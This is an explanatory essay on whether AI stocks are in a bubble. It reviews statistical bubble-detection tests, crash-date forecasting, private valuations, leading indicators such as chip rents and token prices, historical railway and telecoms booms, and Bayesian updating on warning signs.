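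Suppose a share has these eleven monthly prices, in dollars: 100, 101, 103, 104, 103, 102, 104, 108, 116, 132 and 104. From the sixth month to the tenth, the amount above $100 doubles every month. The table shows the results of a simplified test that uses plain prices and leaves out the recent changes.

| Prices used | Latest price | Estimate of δ | Test result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 6 | $102 | 0.41 | −1.8 |
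| First 7 | $104 | 0.38 | −1.8 |
| First 8 | $108 | 0.90 | −0.2 |
| First 9 | $116 | 1.78 | 2.1 |
| First 10 | $132 | 2.02 | 6.0 |
| All 11 | $104 | 0.32 | −2.1 |

The usual threshold is close to zero, because the regression tends to underestimate δ and prices that wander randomly mostly give negative results. The test therefore signals a bubble at $116, three months after the explosive growth began. An economist who ran the test only once, on all eleven prices, would find no bubble.

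An explosive price could also reflect explosive profits. Phillips and his co-authors therefore run the same test on dividends, which can't explain the boom if only prices are explosive. They show that a changing discount rate still could. They dated the start of the Nasdaq's explosive growth to June 1995, a year and a half before Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance".

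Their method works less well when the data contain several bubbles. Every regression starts from the same first price, so an early boom and crash remain in the calculation and can mask a later boom. In *Testing for multiple bubbles*, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015) let the starting point move as well as the end point. With 100 prices and a minimum stretch of 20, this raises the number of regressions from 81 to 3,321. In a long history of the S&P 500, the new method picked out the well-known booms and crashes, while the older one found far fewer.

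### False alarms and AI shares

These tests can indicate a bubble when a market has only become more volatile. Suppose a share that usually moves by 1% a day begins to move by 3%. A few weeks of chance gains can now take it to a price it would almost never have reached before. If the test's threshold was designed for daily moves of a constant size, the rise will look explosive even though the price is still moving at random. AI shares often go through such volatile periods, especially around earnings reports.

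In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) adapt the test to changing volatility. They measure average volatility over each stretch of prices and choose their threshold by simulating random prices whose volatility also changes. For 1,000 daily prices, the threshold for the start of a bubble is about 0.69, compared with about 0.02 for the older test. The result must also stay above the threshold for two months, which prevents many false alarms but means that an investor using the rule in real time would detect a bubble two months late.

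They applied both tests to 12 large technology and chip companies. For 2022 to 2026, the older test found bubbles in 11 of them and the new one found bubbles in six: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The table gives five of their dates, four for single companies and one for the dot-com boom.

| | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
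| Nasdaq index | April 1995 | September 2000 |
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 | September 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | still under way in early 2026 |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | still under way in early 2026 |

The dates are less exact than they look. Two of the paper's own charts place Nvidia's episode between January and August 2024. Sarkar and Wells found no explosive growth in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026, so their evidence suggests the boom was limited to particular companies.

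"Bubble" is also too strong a word for some of these episodes, because Sarkar and Wells tested only prices. Nvidia's episode began after an unexpectedly good earnings report, and much of the rise in its share price reflected profits it had earned. They say the bubble collapsed in September 2024, but only the acceleration in the share price ended then. The shares were at $147 two months later, and the company was worth $4.49 trillion in March 2026.

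The evidence for Alphabet and TSMC is weaker than a definite start date implies. Of the 12 companies, only Micron had a δ clearly above 1 after allowing for the margin of error. About one random price series in ten would also pass the threshold, so one false positive among 12 companies would not be surprising.

The test also misses some bubbles. In simulations, it detected about 98% of those that began a fifth of the way through the data and lasted until the middle. It detected only 64% of shorter bubbles that began halfway through, though the older test detected even fewer, at 53%.

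### Being right too early

Dating the start of the bubble to April 1995 is the method's greatest success, but it also shows how little the method helps with timing. The Nasdaq stood at about 820 at the beginning of that month. On 10 March 2000 it reached 5,048.62, more than six times as high. Even after it fell to about 1,114 in October 2002, it was still 36% above its level when the bubble supposedly began.

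An investor who sold her shares in April 1995 missed the whole boom, and even at the bottom of the crash in October 2002 she could not have bought them back at the price she had sold them for. Selling need not have left her worse off, because ten-year US government bonds paid about 7% a year in 1995, and with interest reinvested at that rate she would have been up about 66% by October 2002. But for most of that time, selling would have looked like a serious mistake. Anyone who had borrowed shares to bet on a fall would almost certainly have had to give up long before 2000.

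Greenspan's later warning, in December 1996, worked out better. The index was then at about 1,300, and the crash eventually took it below that level, but only after it had nearly quadrupled.

### Forecasting the date of a crash

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues developed a method that does give a date. They assume that investors copy one another, so that a bubble grows ever faster while the price swings up and down at shortening intervals. The log-periodic formula describes this pattern:

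ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m × cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

p(t) is the price, and t_c is the critical time at which the pattern must end, when a crash is most likely. The second term produces the accelerating rise, and the cosine produces the swings. B is a number fitted to the data in this formula, whereas it was the bubble in the first. An analyst finds the values of the seven unknowns that best fit past prices and reads off t_c.

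Because the method has seven adjustable numbers, it can fit many price charts, including some with no bubble. Small changes in the data can also shift the predicted date a lot. Wang and Chen list unstable fits and false positives among the method's weaknesses.

Sornette's method of forecasting when bubbles will end has a mixed published record, with some bad failures, so investors have little reason to trust the next date it gives. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou forecast that American shares would fall severely from early 2003 until some time in the first half of 2004, but the S&P 500 rose by about 26% in 2003. In 2003 they found no housing bubble in the United States and warned that one in Britain could burst before the end of the year. British house prices kept rising until 2007, and the American housing market brought on the financial crisis. They did better in 2005, when they expected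 American house prices to turn in about the middle of 2006.

### Bubbles in some layers of the industry

Wang and Chen concluded in May 2026 that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw the greatest risk in the valuations of private model developers, in companies selling applications built on other companies' models, and in speculative data-centre projects. They thought the leading chip makers and cloud companies were much better supported because they already had revenue and profits.

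This is a sensible way to divide the question, but the paper contains no new test of it, and Wang and Chen say they present no new estimates. Most of the paper is a review of earlier research and a plan for future work. The plan would combine five kinds of evidence: how exposed a company is to AI, its fundamental value, the behaviour of its share price, the hype around it, and whether its capital spending can pay for itself. Their first hypothesis for a later study is that signs of a bubble are stronger in private developers, application companies and speculative data centres than in profitable suppliers. That is nearly the same as their conclusion, which is therefore an informed judgement that still needs testing.

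Sarkar and Wells found the most explosive prices among chip companies, which seems to conflict with Wang and Chen's view that this layer is the best supported. Both could be right if chip makers' profits were growing explosively too. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the part of each price that profits can explain and test the rest for explosive growth, which is one of the steps Wang and Chen propose.

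They measure that remainder as the logarithm of price minus the logarithm of estimated fundamental value. On 3 December, Anthropic's remainder was 0.39 using Damodaran's estimate but 2.7 using New Constructs' worst case, so Fama's objection applies here too.

### Companies without a daily price

Private model developers are among the companies Wang and Chen most suspect of being in a bubble, but none of the price tests could have examined them. Anthropic had no public share price until 19 November 2026, and OpenAI still has none. A private company gets a new valuation when it raises money, perhaps once or twice a year. Those valuations are far too few for a regression that needs at least a hundred prices, and they don't show volatility or what happened between funding rounds.

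Each valuation is also less informative than a market price. The company negotiates it with a few chosen investors, and people who think it too high have no practical way to bet against the shares. The new investors also often receive rights that other shareholders lack. Suppose a fund pays $10 billion for 1% of a developer, with the right to get its money back before anyone else. Journalists will report that the developer is worth $1 trillion. If another company later buys the developer for $500 billion, the fund still receives $10 billion, while an ordinary 1% stake brings in a little less than $5 billion. The fund paid partly for that protection, so the ordinary shares were worth less than the $1 trillion valuation implied.

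Greenwood and colleagues' method fails for a similar reason. It requires an industry with at least ten listed companies and two years of returns, and frontier developers have never met that requirement. Nvidia's and Alphabet's share prices are published daily, but they are a poor substitute because both companies have other customers and other businesses.

Anthropic's flotation has begun to fill the gap, but by 4 December its shares had traded on only 11 days. The smallest sample for which Sarkar and Wells calculated their thresholds is 100 prices, which Anthropic will not have until about mid-April 2027.

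## Which signs would show which assumption failing

Most of the assumptions behind AI investment have some public measure, and investors can learn more by watching those measures than by watching share prices. A fall in share prices does not show which assumption has failed. For example, AI shares fell in early November 2026 partly because American voters had backed limits on new data centres, even though those limits could make existing data centres more valuable.

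### One measure for each assumption

The levels in the fifth column are rough judgements, not established thresholds.

| Assumption | Public measure | How often | Latest value | Level that would count against it | Common false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models keep improving | Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | After major releases | 174 (November) | A gain of less than 5 points in a year | One disappointing model, or developers holding models back |
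| Customers keep paying | Anthropic's revenue | Quarterly | $17.0 billion, up 47% in a quarter | Growth below 10% a quarter for a year | Customers moving to a rival, or a shortage of computers |
| Prices hold | Average price Ramp's customers pay for a million tokens | Monthly | Down 21% in the month to early November | Total spending falls for three months while token use rises | New users choosing cheap models for simple work |
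| Chips last | Rent that customers actually pay for an H100 | At least weekly | $2.74 an hour (mid-October) | Below about $1.40 before late 2027 | A switch to longer contracts |
| Lenders keep lending | Interest rate on new bonds secured on a data centre | At each sale | About 7% (June) | Above 10%, or no sales for three months | A jump in the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds |

The 10% growth rate comes from Anthropic's contracts. At that rate, revenue would average about $207 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, just enough to keep the company's computing bills at their present share of revenue. A slowdown from 47% to 12% would look bad, but Anthropic could still pay its bills.

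The level for rents is half the October value, because at half the rent, owners in the earlier example would recover less than a quarter of their money. The oldest H100s turn five in late 2027. The limit for lenders' interest rates is 10%, because a data centre that earns 10% leaves nothing for its owner if its loan also costs 10%. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds are a poor guide to that rate, because 96% of the company's debt costs only about 7%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

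The average price of tokens can fall even when no product gets cheaper. If engineers buy 100 million tokens at $10 per million and a support department then buys another 100 million at $2, the average price drops by 40% while the developer's revenue rises by 20%. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks token prices daily, so it could show a price war sooner than Ramp's monthly figures. But only spending data can show whether extra use has made up for lower prices.

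### What each sign means for the three readings

On the middle and strong readings, investors would lose their money if the capability index stalled for years. On the weak reading, they could still earn a return, because most businesses have yet to pay for the models that already exist. Falling customer spending would be worse, because it would mean that even existing models were not spreading to more customers. People who hold the strong reading could still hope that human-level AI would repay investors, but developers would need other funding to keep operating until it arrived.

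A stall in public scores might also be deliberate. Henrikh (2026) recounts in the X thread *Is AI a bubble?* that in September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. If developers withheld their best models, the index would understate what AI can do. That would matter for forecasts of human-level AI, but it would reassure shareholders less, because customers can't pay for models they can't use.

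Prices, rents and interest rates are better evidence of who will profit from AI than of what AI can do, and they can point in opposite directions. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026 by Ornn, which sells data on computing prices, found that the cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model cost. It also argues that demand for open models keeps older chips useful. If so, a shift to open models would count against "prices hold" but in favour of "chips last", hurting Anthropic while helping owners of old data centres.

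### Misreading chip rents

Rents may be the most useful of these measures, because they respond quickly and real customers pay them, but advertised rents can differ widely from transaction prices. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on one index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing last month's advertised price with this month's transaction price would therefore show a 22% fall even if neither price had changed.

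The length of the contract matters even more. Cape Fear Advisors found that data-centre companies charge about $40 million a year for a megawatt of AI computing on contracts of three to six months, over $20 million on three-year contracts, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Suppose an owner rents out half her capacity at $40 million per megawatt and half at $14 million, then moves everything to the longer contracts. Her average rent falls from $27 million to $14 million per megawatt, although the price for each contract length hasn't changed and her income is now safer.

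The most worrying recent evidence is The Information's 30 November report, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, which describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. A few weeks of falling rents do not amount to a halving, however, and the unsold servers would be less worrying if sellers can no longer send them to China than if American customers no longer want them.

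### The alarms since 2025

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones and that DeepSeek said had cost far less to train. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips.

The warnings of autumn 2025 were about share prices and accounting. In October, 54% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey said AI shares were in a bubble. In November, Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that AI chips earn money for only two or three years, so companies that spread the cost over five or six were overstating their profits.

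In 2026 the Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell at least 10% below a recent peak three times, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026). The March fall came soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran and oil prices jumped, so it is hard to attribute to doubts about AI. The July fall was more clearly tied to chip stocks. South Korea's main index dropped by as much as 11% in a day, and 710 WOR's *Nasdaq-100 Dips Into Correction As Global Chip Stocks Plunge* (2026) attributes the sell-off to doubts about returns on AI spending, high share prices and new Chinese competition.

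The third fall began in October and worsened after the midterm elections. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell by 4.4%, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). During the day AMD fell by 15% and CoreWeave by 12%, but Amazon and Alphabet, which already own many data centres, fell by only 2% to 2.5%. That pattern fits a fear of construction delays better than a fear of a lack of demand for AI.

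In *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*, published ten days later, Lango (2026) found seven of 13 warning signals active and concluded that the boom had not yet peaked.

AI shares fell again on 4 December over concerns about revenue, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was behind its sales target. SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day's trading, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Nvidia closed 7.81% lower, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026), but Congress was also questioning its chief executive about advanced chips that had ended up in China.

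| Alarm | Share prices afterwards | Revenue or rents afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025, investors: cheap models will reduce demand for chips | Nvidia recovered by June 2025 | Wrong. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue tripled, from $35.6 billion to $107.6 billion |
| October 2025, fund managers: AI shares are in a bubble | Nasdaq-100 rose 20% in a year, then lost the whole gain | Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year |
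| November 2025, Burry: chips wear out in two or three years | The same | Wrong so far. H100 rents rose |
| July 2026, investors: AI returns will disappoint | Record high on 6 October | Mixed. Nvidia's sales doubled in a year, but Anthropic's growth slowed |
| 5 November 2026, investors: politics will delay data centres | Nasdaq-100 fell further, then partly recovered | Too early to tell |
| 15 November 2026, Lango: no peak yet | Wrong so far. The index was nearly 20% below its peak ten days later | Not about revenue |
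| 30 November 2026, Cahn: more falls to come | AI shares fell sharply on 4 December | OpenAI was nearly 20% below its target |

The fund managers are the hardest to judge. The Nasdaq-100 climbed from its record of about 26,100 points on 29 October 2025 to 31,224 on 6 October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nasdaq 100 sits just half a point from official bear market territory* (2026) put it 19.5% below that peak by 25 November, and about 4% below the 2025 record. It ended the month at 27,065, by the figures in EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). Somebody who sold at the 2025 record and put the money into safe short-term bonds at about 4% would have done roughly as well by the end of November 2026 as somebody who held on, though selling looked like a mistake for most of that summer and autumn.

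Cahn admits he may be "too early yet again" in his hopes for AI in 2027. The pessimists have also been too early. Their warnings about chips and demand have mostly failed, and their warnings about prices came true only after a long rise. OpenAI's shortfall is more direct evidence about whether customers will keep paying, though a company can miss an ambitious target while its sales are still high.

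### Railways in the 1840s

British railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and August 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, nearly 7% of national output, so an investor who waited for building to slow down before selling would have been two years late. The Bank of England raised its interest rate in October 1845, also after share prices had peaked.

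Planned supply was an earlier warning sign. In the session that ended in August 1845, Parliament authorised about 2,700 miles of new railway line, more than the roughly 2,200 miles open at the start of that year. Receipts from passengers and freight slightly more than doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the network grew to 2.7 times its length, so the average mile earned about a fifth less.

Railway investors usually paid a small part of a share's price at first and owed the rest whenever the company called for it. Many signed up for more than they could pay. They were more like a developer with take-or-pay contracts than a modern shareholder, who can lose only what she has already paid. The nearest AI equivalent to the authorised mileage is therefore the size of developers' commitments relative to their revenue. Anthropic is stretched by that measure, since its payments due in the coming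 year slightly exceed its current annual revenue.

### Telecoms from 1996 to 2002

The American telecoms boom followed a 1996 law that opened local telephone markets to competition. By 2000 the industry's investment had roughly doubled, to more than $100 billion a year. The Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 and reached its low in October 2002. By then, the network companies Global Crossing and WorldCom had gone bankrupt.

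Several warning signs appeared before share prices fell. WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but in 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it was doubling only about once a year. At WorldCom's rate, traffic would have grown nearly 160-fold in two years, rather than fourfold. According to the rating agency Moody's, the share of risky corporate borrowers that defaulted rose from about 2% in 1997 to more than 5% in 1999. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in June 1999, the month WorldCom's shares peaked.

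Interest rates also rose before AI shares peaked in October 2026. Reuters reports that higher American rates had worried investors in companies like CoreWeave since late summer. Most other measures showed no warning signs before the peak. H100 rents were higher than a year earlier, and models were improving. CoreWeave's bonds did not reach distressed prices until ten days after the peak, and Anthropic did not report its slower growth until nearly a month after it.

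Demand for AI has also grown faster than demand for telecoms ever did. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 100 days, a rate that WorldCom claimed but that never happened. By the third quarter, however, Anthropic's revenue was taking about 165 days to double, and the company has signed contracts on the assumption that growth will continue for years.

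The AI build-out differs most from the railway and telecoms booms in how long its assets last. Railway lines and fibre-optic cables can earn money for decades, so later owners profited from what the first investors had overbuilt. If AI chips last five years and companies stopped buying them, about a fifth of today's stock would wear out each year. A glut would end sooner, but investors would have much less time to recover their money from later demand. Hyperscalers can also absorb losses with large profits from older businesses, which most new railway and telecoms companies did not have.

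### What share sales can signal

Companies prefer to sell shares when prices are high. In 2000 Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler showed that American shares tended to do badly after years when companies raised an unusually large part of their new money by selling shares instead of borrowing. Anthropic's record offering fits that pattern, but a company with $900 billion of commitments needs cash whether or not its shares are overpriced.

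The first day's trading is also a weak sign. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price and fell about 10% the next day, according to Global Market News' *Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains. Anthropic Plunges 10%. Is the AI Trade Over?* (2026). So few of its shares trade that neither move means much. The average first-day gain across many offerings is more informative. In 1999 it was about 70% for new American shares, compared with around 20% in a typical year.

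Founders, staff and early investors usually agree not to sell their shares for a period after a flotation, called a lock-up. If Anthropic's lasts the customary 180 days, it will end in mid-May 2027. If insiders then sold 6% of the company, as much as was sold in the flotation, they would double the number of shares available for trading, which could lower the price without any bad news about AI. A 2001 study of 1,948 lock-ups by Laura Field and Gordon Hanka found that prices fell by about 1.5% on average over the three days around the end of the lock-up. Staff who have most of their wealth in one company have good reason to sell even if they expect it to prosper. It would be more worrying if executives sold nearly everything they were allowed to.

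A failed offering is a stronger signal than a successful one, especially for small companies. Cahn points out that AI start-ups spend most of their money on computing and have few staff to lay off, so they can't cut costs and wait for better times as software companies did in 2022. They must sell shares at a lower price or close. He adds that many venture funds have already spent all of their 2026 budgets. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers told MarketWatch that many stock-market investors already own so many technology shares that they have little cash left to buy more when prices fall.

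### Revising an estimate

A sign is useful only if it appears more often before a crash than at other times. Let p be the chance of a crash before the sign appears, t the chance of seeing the sign if a crash is coming, and f the chance of seeing it if none is. After the sign appears, the chance of a crash is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance of a crash, meaning that AI shares fall by at least 40% within two years. In the historical study described earlier, the chance was 14% for an American industry picked at random and 53% for industries whose shares had doubled. Then H100 rents halve. If rents would halve before 60% of crashes, and in 20% of cases without a crash, her new estimate is (0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 56%.

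She would learn much less from a 10% fall in the Nasdaq-100. Almost every crash begins with one, but many such falls are followed by a recovery, as those in March and July were. The table assumes that such a fall occurs in 95% of the cases that end in a crash and 80% of those that do not.

| Starting estimate | After rents halve | If rents do not halve | After a 10% fall in the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
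| 14% | 33% | 8% | 16% |
| 30% | 56% | 18% | 34% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | 54% |

The last row is close to what some people were betting in October. Henrikh cites odds of 21% that AI would "collapse" by mid-2027, or roughly 50% over two years if the risk stayed constant. But by "collapse" those bettors may have meant something other than a 40% fall.

All the alarm rates are assumptions, because there have been too few AI crashes to measure them. If rents halved in 40% of the cases without a crash, instead of 20%, the investor's estimate would rise from 30% to only 39%, instead of 56%. She also has to avoid counting the same news twice. Suppose CoreWeave's borrowing costs jumped a week after rents halved. Treating the jump as a separate sign with the same alarm rates would raise her estimate from 56% to 79%, but if lenders were only reacting to the lower rents, it should stay at 56%.
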